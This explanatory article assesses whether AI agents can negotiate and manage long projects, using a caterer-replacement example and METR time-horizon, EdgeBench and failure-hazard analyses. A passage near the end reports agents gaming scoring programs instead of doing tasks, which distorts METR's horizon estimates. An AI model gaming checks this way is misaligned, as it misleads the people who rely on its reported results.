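# Can AI agents negotiate and manage projects within a few years?

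## What does it take to negotiate a deal or manage a project?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT, that acts through tools, receives the results and continues until it determines that the task is done. Its tools might be a web browser, an email account, a calendar, a phone line or a terminal for running code. Software development adopted agents early. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes how assistants that suggested code as a programmer typed gave way to agents that plan and make changes.

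A lot of office work depends on other people. Someone has to call suppliers, negotiate prices, get six colleagues into one room, and keep the plan going when others are late or change their minds. Whether agents will be able to do this within a few years is an open question, partly because it is hard to define what "able" would mean.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness determines much that a user might credit to the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it keeps its notes, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,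 a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and model together. A good model can therefore score badly because its harness is poor.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, which may be a report that the work is finished or a question for the user.

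This cycle ends when the model stops calling tools, and nothing in the cycle itself checks that the job is done. The prompt also grows with every round, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. That is probably harmless in an afternoon of coding, but in a four-week job, a supplier's remark on the phone on day three may be reduced to half a line in a summary. Since the model does nothing between rounds, the harness also has to restart it when the supplier calls back.

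### Replacing the caterer

Suppose an office of eighty people wants a new caterer for its daily lunch. The current contract renews for a year unless the office gives notice by Sunday 31 May. On Monday 4 May the office manager tells an agent to find a replacement for at most $15 a head, get three quotes by phone and arrange a tasting for the six people on the lunch committee. The firm is the agent's principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. Each caterer is a counterpart, the person or agent on the other side of a call or negotiation.

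The first rounds look much like coding. The model requests a web search, the harness returns a list of caterers, and the model picks three and requests a phone call. The work slows down once the calls begin. Caterer A quotes $13.50 but leaves out delivery. The only person who sets prices at caterer B is away until Thursday. Caterer C needs a headcount and a list of allergies before it will quote a price, so the agent has to go back to the office manager, who is in meetings all day. A week later, the agent has three quotes that aren't directly comparable, which are $13.50 plus delivery, $16 with everything included, and $14.50 with a twelve-month minimum.

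So it offers B the twelve-month term that C had asked for, in return for a price of $14.75 and the right to cancel on thirty days' notice. B agrees on the phone. Meanwhile, four of the six committee members can come to a tasting on the 19th, one can't, and one hasn't answered. The committee holds the tasting on the 21st instead and chooses B. On Friday the 29th, B writes that the price is now $15.60, or $14.75 without Fridays.

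The agent has no authority to pay $15.60, and its other options are all bad. It could go back to A, whose quote may have lapsed. It could let the old contract renew, which would waste a month of everybody's time. Or it could give notice anyway and bargain afterwards, which would put eighty lunches at risk. A competent office manager would ring B to find out whether the increase is a bluff, ring A within the hour, and warn her boss.

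### What the caterer adds to a coding task

For comparison, one test task from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. This takes skilled people about an hour. The files contain everything the agent needs, and they don't change while it works. If the script is wrong, the agent can try again. A program scores the result.

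The lunch job is a messy task, one with unclear goals, weak feedback, changing conditions or other people whose actions matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's account of that suite, breaks messiness into 16 yes-or-no factors and gives a task one point for each that applies. For example, a task has a "dynamic environment" if things that matter to success change even when the agent does nothing. It allows irreversible mistakes if someone at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of making an error in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the highest score they could still get.

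By a rough count, the catering job scores between 10 and 13 points. It clearly misses only three, because the agent doesn't have to modify its own code or make itself generally more capable, and changing caterers isn't novel. None of the METR tasks that Kwa and colleagues rated scored above 8. The count covers suspected difficulties for machines and is a poor guide to difficulty for people, since office managers change caterers all the time. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they favoured factors they expected to trouble the models of the day.

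Private information is one of the more damaging of these points. B knows the lowest price it would take and how badly it wants the work, and the agent knows about the $15 ceiling. Neither can look up the other's number, and either can mislead. A bug in a program is hidden too, but searching for it doesn't change it. If the agent tries to find B's lowest price by asking on the phone, "could you do it for under $15?", it reveals roughly where the ceiling is and can't take that back in a later call.

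The agent also has to deal with other people's delays and interests. It can't hurry the person who sets B's prices, and it has to guess whether a reminder will help or annoy. B's salesperson may earn more on a long contract, and the committee member who hasn't answered may simply like the old caterer. While the agent waits, its information goes out of date. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how assumptions that an agent stored early in a long task become wrong when the world changes between planning and acting, and how small disturbances then accumulate. Its examples are technical, such as a changed database layout. B's new price creates the same problem, though somebody at B may have timed the change deliberately.

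A programmer can usually return to yesterday's version of the code, but an office that has given its old caterer notice can't take it back unless the caterer agrees. The order of steps therefore matters a great deal. If the agent gives notice before B, the new caterer, has signed, B will be dealing with a customer who has no alternative.

The goal can also change. "At most $15" was the office manager's guess at what would be acceptable. After the tasting, the committee may like the food enough to raise the limit by a dollar, or the finance department may cut it to $14. An agent that follows the 4 May instruction exactly could still order a lunch that nobody eats.

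Finally, a tester can run code and see whether the tests pass, but no program can score how good a deal is. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. If a travel agent program reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A program can check for a signed contract with B in the same way. It can't check whether $14.75 was a good price, because nobody outside B knows what B would have taken, and whether B was a good choice may not be clear until September.

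This contrast applies to a self-contained coding task, not to a professional programmer's whole job, which also involves managers, colleagues and vague requests. The other people in the lunch job can also help. A caterer who hears a muddled request will ask what the caller meant, and a wrong date in an email usually requires only an apology, whereas one wrong character can stop a program from running. An agent might even have some advantages, since it could ring thirty caterers instead of three and keep reminding the silent committee member without embarrassment.

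### Three claims

"Agents can negotiate and manage projects" could mean any of these, in rising order of strength:

- The parts claim: agents do the parts. They ring for quotes, compare them, make a counter-offer, find a date. The office manager decides what happens next and notices when something has slipped.
- The approval claim: an agent does the whole job, from the request on 4 May to the first delivered lunch, while a person approves key steps such as giving notice and signing.
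- The unsupervised claim: an agent does the whole job with nobody watching, as reliably as a competent professional.

The parts claim and the approval claim differ more than it may seem, because a lot of management is working out how the parts affect each other. For example, no single call or calendar search would show that a tasting on the 21st leaves only ten days to fix anything that goes wrong.

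The approval claim also depends on approval taking little of the office manager's time. If she has to reread every email and listen to every call before she can say yes, she is redoing the job, and the claim fails even if the lunch is delivered. Coding harnesses already have approval gates. Bolin explains that Codex has standing instructions on when the model should ask for permission to run a command, and a catering harness could require the same permission before a signature. Phone calls are harder to gate because an agent can make a promise in one sentence.

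To meet the unsupervised claim, an agent must do as well as a competent professional, who also makes mistakes. It can still ask questions. A good office manager would take B's new price to her boss, and a good agent should do the same. But an unsupervised agent has to recognise for itself when to ask, and nobody will catch the error if it doesn't.

### Demonstrations, success rates and use

If a company publishes a recording of its agent replacing a caterer from start to finish, that demonstration shows the task is possible. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends this kind of evidence. It recommends that researchers run agents on a few long, messy tasks in real settings and read the records closely, with a person stepping in when something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent. A best case works as an early warning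 because what an agent can do under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of the same kind, in which an AI would have to earn $1 million from a stake of $100,000.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. Unless the experimenters document each intervention, nobody can tell the agent's work from theirs, and the approval claim depends on that distinction. A single success also doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. If an agent completes the catering job one time in five, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the successful attempt is the one that ends up in the recording. That success rate would be fine for some coding work, where the programmer can run the agent ten times and keep whichever version passes the tests, but the office can't phone B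 ten times and keep the best call.

A success rate measures how often an agent completes a task. It requires many attempts at tasks fixed in advance, usually scored by a program. METR condenses such results into one number, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores on fixed tests can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Anyone who can specify a task precisely enough to test it can also train a model on it, so scores may rise faster than ability. Scores may also be too low because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a website limiting how many requests it accepts. A test of the catering job would also need something to play the caterer, probably another language model, and the score would depend on how hard that model bargains.

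An agent's success rate, even when measured accurately, is only part of its reliability. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each job, an office that uses it to change ten suppliers in a year has a 35% chance that all ten changes go well (0.9¹⁰). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to add four other criteria: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

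They score the repeatability of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at one task that succeed, and average this over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same 90% success rate over ten kinds of job can therefore score differently. One that always completes nine of them and always fails at the tenth scores 1, while one with a 90% chance at each scores 0.64. The office manager could learn which job to keep away from the first agent, but the second might fail at any of them.

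For the claim that agents can work unsupervised, the severity of their failures may matter even more. A plain success rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that reports it couldn't get a third quote, which sets the office back a morning, and one that cancels the old contract with no new one in place, which leaves the office without lunch for a month.

How much firms use agents depends on people as well as on what agents can do. Use can lag behind ability because a firm worries about who pays for a mistake or has never thought to try an agent. Firms can also use agents for work they do badly, since an office that overpays by a dollar a head may never find out. The most informative measure is how much authority people give an agent. Collecting quotes, sending offers in the firm's name and signing contracts require very different amounts of trust, and a firm that reports "using agents for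 purchasing" might mean any of them.

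## How fast are agents gaining ability at long tasks?

Replacing the caterer takes four weeks but perhaps only ten hours of work. Since 2025 METR has published estimates of how many hours of skilled human work an agent can handle in a single task, though only for computer work that involves nobody else. The estimates rise from under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The upward trend is clear, but its speed is less certain, and the newest estimates are rough because METR had very few tasks that long.

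### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to use a graphics chip to speed up a trading-strategy testing tool by a factor of 30. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

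METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with roughly the instructions and tools the agents will get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long (the square root of 30 × 120).

For the original suite of 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks in the two harder parts of the suite, so a model with a 50% success rate isn't being compared with people who always succeed. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those tasks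 themselves.

To test an agent, METR puts a model in a harness, tunes the combination on a small separate set of tasks, and then runs it about six times on each task in the main set (eight times in the original paper). When a task produces a graded score instead of a pass or fail, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance and counts any lower score as a failure.

It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

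*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and *t* is the time the task takes people. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The fit estimates *h* and β. *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

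Because of the logarithms, only the ratio between the task's length and the horizon matters. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, the curve gives a 77% chance of success at a 30-minute task and a 23% chance at an eight-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

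### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

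The people METR times are new to the task, which inflates its estimates of how long tasks take. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real problems from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a two-hour task for a freelancer takes 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the project. An office manager who has worked with a committee for years has a similar advantage over a temp.

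METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. By this definition, asking thirty caterers for a price is thirty short tasks. Getting from thirty prices to one signed contract is closer to a single long task, since each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

Finally, the horizon applies to the kinds of work in the suite, and METR expects horizons for other economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. He objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers.

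His point about the sample casts more doubt on any single horizon than on the growth rate. If every human time were recorded as twice its true length, every model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which could easily be the case because METR relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks.

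### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, and calculated new horizons for 14 models. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The table's values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January release, so they are uncorrected. The Opus 4.6 value comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and wrote it two days after the correction. The Mythos Preview value comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder.

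| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | before |
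| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added to METR's page in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | after |

The intervals are wide even in the middle of the table, and changing the tasks can change a value substantially. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the new one. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single value because errors tend to shift all models' horizons in the same direction. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every horizon.

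The horizon grew roughly 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months.

### How quickly the horizon doubles

METR's own doubling times come from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, for models from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to early 2025. The January 2026 release gives these figures, with intervals where METR published them:

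| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using the original suite's values for models before 2023 |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. These doubling times all predate the March correction, which lowered the horizons estimated for recent models, so the true doubling times are probably somewhat longer.

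Within a column of the table, growth appears to have sped up around 2024. Comparing columns shows that some of the speed depends on which tasks METR uses. Between the two suites, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the people who labelled the bugs underestimated how long the easy ones would take someone unfamiliar with the project.

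*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, also finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capabilities. The acceleration coincides with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint about the original suite. Only 14 of its tasks were in the length range that mattered most for the newest models, so getting one or two more of them right raised the horizon noticeably. Most of the 14 were machine-learning tasks or security puzzles that involve finding hidden text, and OpenAI had said publicly that it trained its Codex models for those skills. The post argues that the chart is a poor guide to other skills because it measures what AI companies are already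 working on, though it doesn't accuse them of training for the chart. The warning about other kinds of work seems right, but the gains in software are still real.

### Where the measurement runs out

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of it. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Completing one more or one fewer of those five changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. In May, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

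The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, presumably because paying several professionals for days of work is expensive, and half of them may not finish.

This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. We can't tell from the suite whether the jump is real or a statistical accident. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the two results give little idea of how much better the newer model is.

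Cheating makes the highest estimates even harder to interpret. Sometimes an agent gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for these runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, it reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

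The highest of those values is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the choice of counting rule changes the result by about 20 months of progress. The horizon is lower when cheated runs count as failures than when they count as successes. The low figure is the sensible one for someone who wants to hire an agent, since a faked result can be worse than an admission of failure. It may still understate what the model could have done if it had attempted the task honestly.

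On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, but that is closer to METR's figure for models since 2023 than to the seven months in the first paper.

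The models did less well on the new open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgement about quality, as does deciding whether a caterer's food is good enough to justify another dollar a head. But these are only two tasks, and neither result shows how quickly models are improving at that kind of judgement.

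OpenAI gets around the shortage of long tests differently, by estimating how often agents complete its researchers' actual work. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. The calculation is crude, since it uses two points for each date and both horizons lie near or beyond the edge of the measured range. Still, it suggests that the horizon on real research work is several times shorter than on METR's suite but is growing at a broadly similar pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are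 Wrong*, Naam looks at 80% success instead and finds much slower growth than METR-based projections imply.

### Twelve hours with feedback

The time horizon measures whether an agent finishes a task. For a job that lasts weeks, it also matters whether the agent improves as it works. In July 2026, ByteDance Seed, a research group at the company that created TikTok, published *EdgeBench* to measure this.

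The benchmark has 134 tasks, and the agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. According to the developers' records, experts spent an average of 57 hours per task, and up to 320. Software and science make up more than half of the tasks. Another 19 are professional tasks in areas such as finance, law and healthcare, each of which would take an experienced person about three days. Many of these include rounds of feedback meant to resemble a client's reviews. The rest are optimisation problems, formal mathematics and games.

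The agent works in one sealed environment and can submit its work to another, where a judge program scores it against hidden criteria and sends back a score or comments. It can then revise and submit again. ByteDance Seed tracks the best score so far, and finds that the average over all tasks closely follows this curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)ᵏ)

*S*(*t*) is the average best score after *t* hours, *S*max is the ceiling the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and *k* sets how sharply the curve climbs. The developers' explanation is that each solved part of a task helps unlock others, so progress starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again when little remains to unlock. They could predict the average scores for the second half of a 12-hour run from the first six and a half hours, with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. The curve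 fits only averages, and on a single task an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

Agents earned most of their score in the early hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main comparison, averaged 39 points out of 100 after two hours and 51 after twelve. To test whether the later gains were just luck from repeated tries, ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each totaling 12 hours. One continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, scored 36.1. So the agent benefited from what it had learned earlier in the run, though the best of six fresh starts still reached most of the continuous run's score.

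The developers' main claim is that agents' "learning speed", the average number of points an agent gains in two hours, doubles about every three months. They measured it on 18 tasks where different models' first attempts scored similarly, about 7 points on average, so that newer models wouldn't look faster merely because they had more prior knowledge. Learning speed grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which alone would imply a doubling every 74 days. The three-month figure comes from a line through the two best models at each release date.

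This trend is in learning speed, while METR's is in task length, so the similar doubling times don't directly confirm each other. An agent that learns twice as fast can't necessarily handle tasks twice as long. The trend also covers less than a year and only 18 tasks, and it can't last on this scale, because an agent that starts at 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.

*EdgeBench* shows that current agents can use feedback to improve their work over many hours, if they get enough of it. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 submissions raised that score by a tenth of a point or more. An agent negotiating with caterer B would get much less feedback, perhaps three or four replies in a month, and B would remember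 every bad offer.

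## Why do agents fail on long tasks?

Agents fail on long tasks partly because errors compound. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step of a job right, and one wrong step ruins the job. It completes a 10-step job 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a 50-step job only 8% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs half its errors, the chance that a step goes wrong for good falls to 2.5%, and the success rates rise to 78% and 28%. To complete a 50-step job 80% of the time, it would need to get about 99.6% of the steps right, counting those it repairs.

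The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any uncaught error makes the task fail. Office tasks can often succeed despite an uncaught error, but one error can also cause others. An agent that writes down 60 lunches instead of 80 will give the wrong headcount to every caterer it rings.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's tasks, with time in place of steps. In his model, an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The chance that it gets through a task of length *t* is

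*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the hazard rate, the risk of failure per minute. The success rate falls to one half when *t* equals ln 2/λ, so the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Since λ is the only parameter to fit, one measured horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord drew these one-parameter curves over METR's results for six agents and found that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two parameters. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

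The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting mistakes, but he notes that mixing strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern.

METR's newer results fit the model less well. Metavert lists 50% and 80% horizons from METR's data file, calculated after the March 2026 correction. The predicted 80% horizons below are 0.32 times the 50% horizons.

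| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
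| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes (96–402) |

All six models fall short of the prediction. For most of them the shortfall could be noise, since the prediction lies inside the interval, but for Opus 4.6 the prediction is 3.9 hours and METR's figure is 70 minutes. The six results also aren't independent, because all the models attempted the same tasks.

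The success rate a task requires makes a big difference to what someone can delegate. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a long working day at a 50% success rate, but of little more than an hour at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the ratio between them isn't shrinking. If a model's 50% horizon is six times its 80% horizon, then at METR's current doubling time of 129 days, a model released about 11 months later would have an 80% horizon equal to the first model's 50% horizon.

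### Why the gap is wider than predicted

Some of the gap probably comes from how METR fits its curve. The curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve much flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Opus's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. For a 50% horizon of 9 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the gap disappears.

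The failures on easy tasks were real, however, and an office manager would want to know about them.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of times measured from a single person fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If a task labelled as 30 minutes takes two hours, an agent that fails at it seems to have failed at something easy. METR's rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 76 minutes. This 80% horizon is still about half of what a constant hazard predicts, and METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

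Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, with a constant risk of failure per minute within each task. If the agent completes 90% of the easy 12-hour tasks and 10% of the hard ones, it completes half overall, so its 50% horizon is 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is about two and a half hours, compared with 3.9 if all tasks were equally difficult, because the hard tasks lower its success rate even at short lengths. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that such differences are large. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen.

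Researchers disagree about how much variation in difficulty among tasks of similar length affects METR's time horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task its own difficulty and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, and that the best models' horizons were about six minutes. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation because it is fitted to easy and hard tasks together. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for differences in difficulty. The 80% horizon is clearly much shorter than the 50% horizon, but how much shorter is uncertain.

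The hazard might also fall as a task goes on. An agent that has understood the problem and got the first part working may be less likely to fail later. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which adds a number κ to Ord's formula:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

The number *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 1.8 hours for Opus 4.6. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted Hamilton's result in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

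A constant hazard may still explain why agents fail on long tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same overall curve as a falling hazard. Zhao separates the two explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed at a one-hour task equals the chance that one run succeeds at a two-hour task, even when tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard falls within each task, the chance that both runs succeed instead matches that of one run at a task longer than two hours, and if it rises, at a task shorter than two hours.

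For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, Zhao finds less than twice as long, which is evidence against a falling hazard. On the newer suite, the result depends on the source of the human times. When he uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions, he can't rule out a constant or falling hazard for any of the ten strongest models. Even a clear result could be interpreted in two ways, because the difficulty of tasks for agents might grow faster than the time humans need to complete them. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

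The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. For Opus 4.6, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR's curve, which passes through a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, implies about 20 seconds. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Succeeding every time

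A firm that gives an agent the same kind of job every week needs it to succeed repeatedly. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If each run has an independent 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 43% (0.9⁸). Testers estimate pass^k by running the task more than *k* times and calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If seven of eight runs succeed, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 75%.

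A benchmark's pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It depends on whether the agent keeps failing at the same tasks. GPT-5, for example, always solved about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is 50% and its pass^8 is 33%. An agent with a 50% chance at every task would have the same average success rate but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

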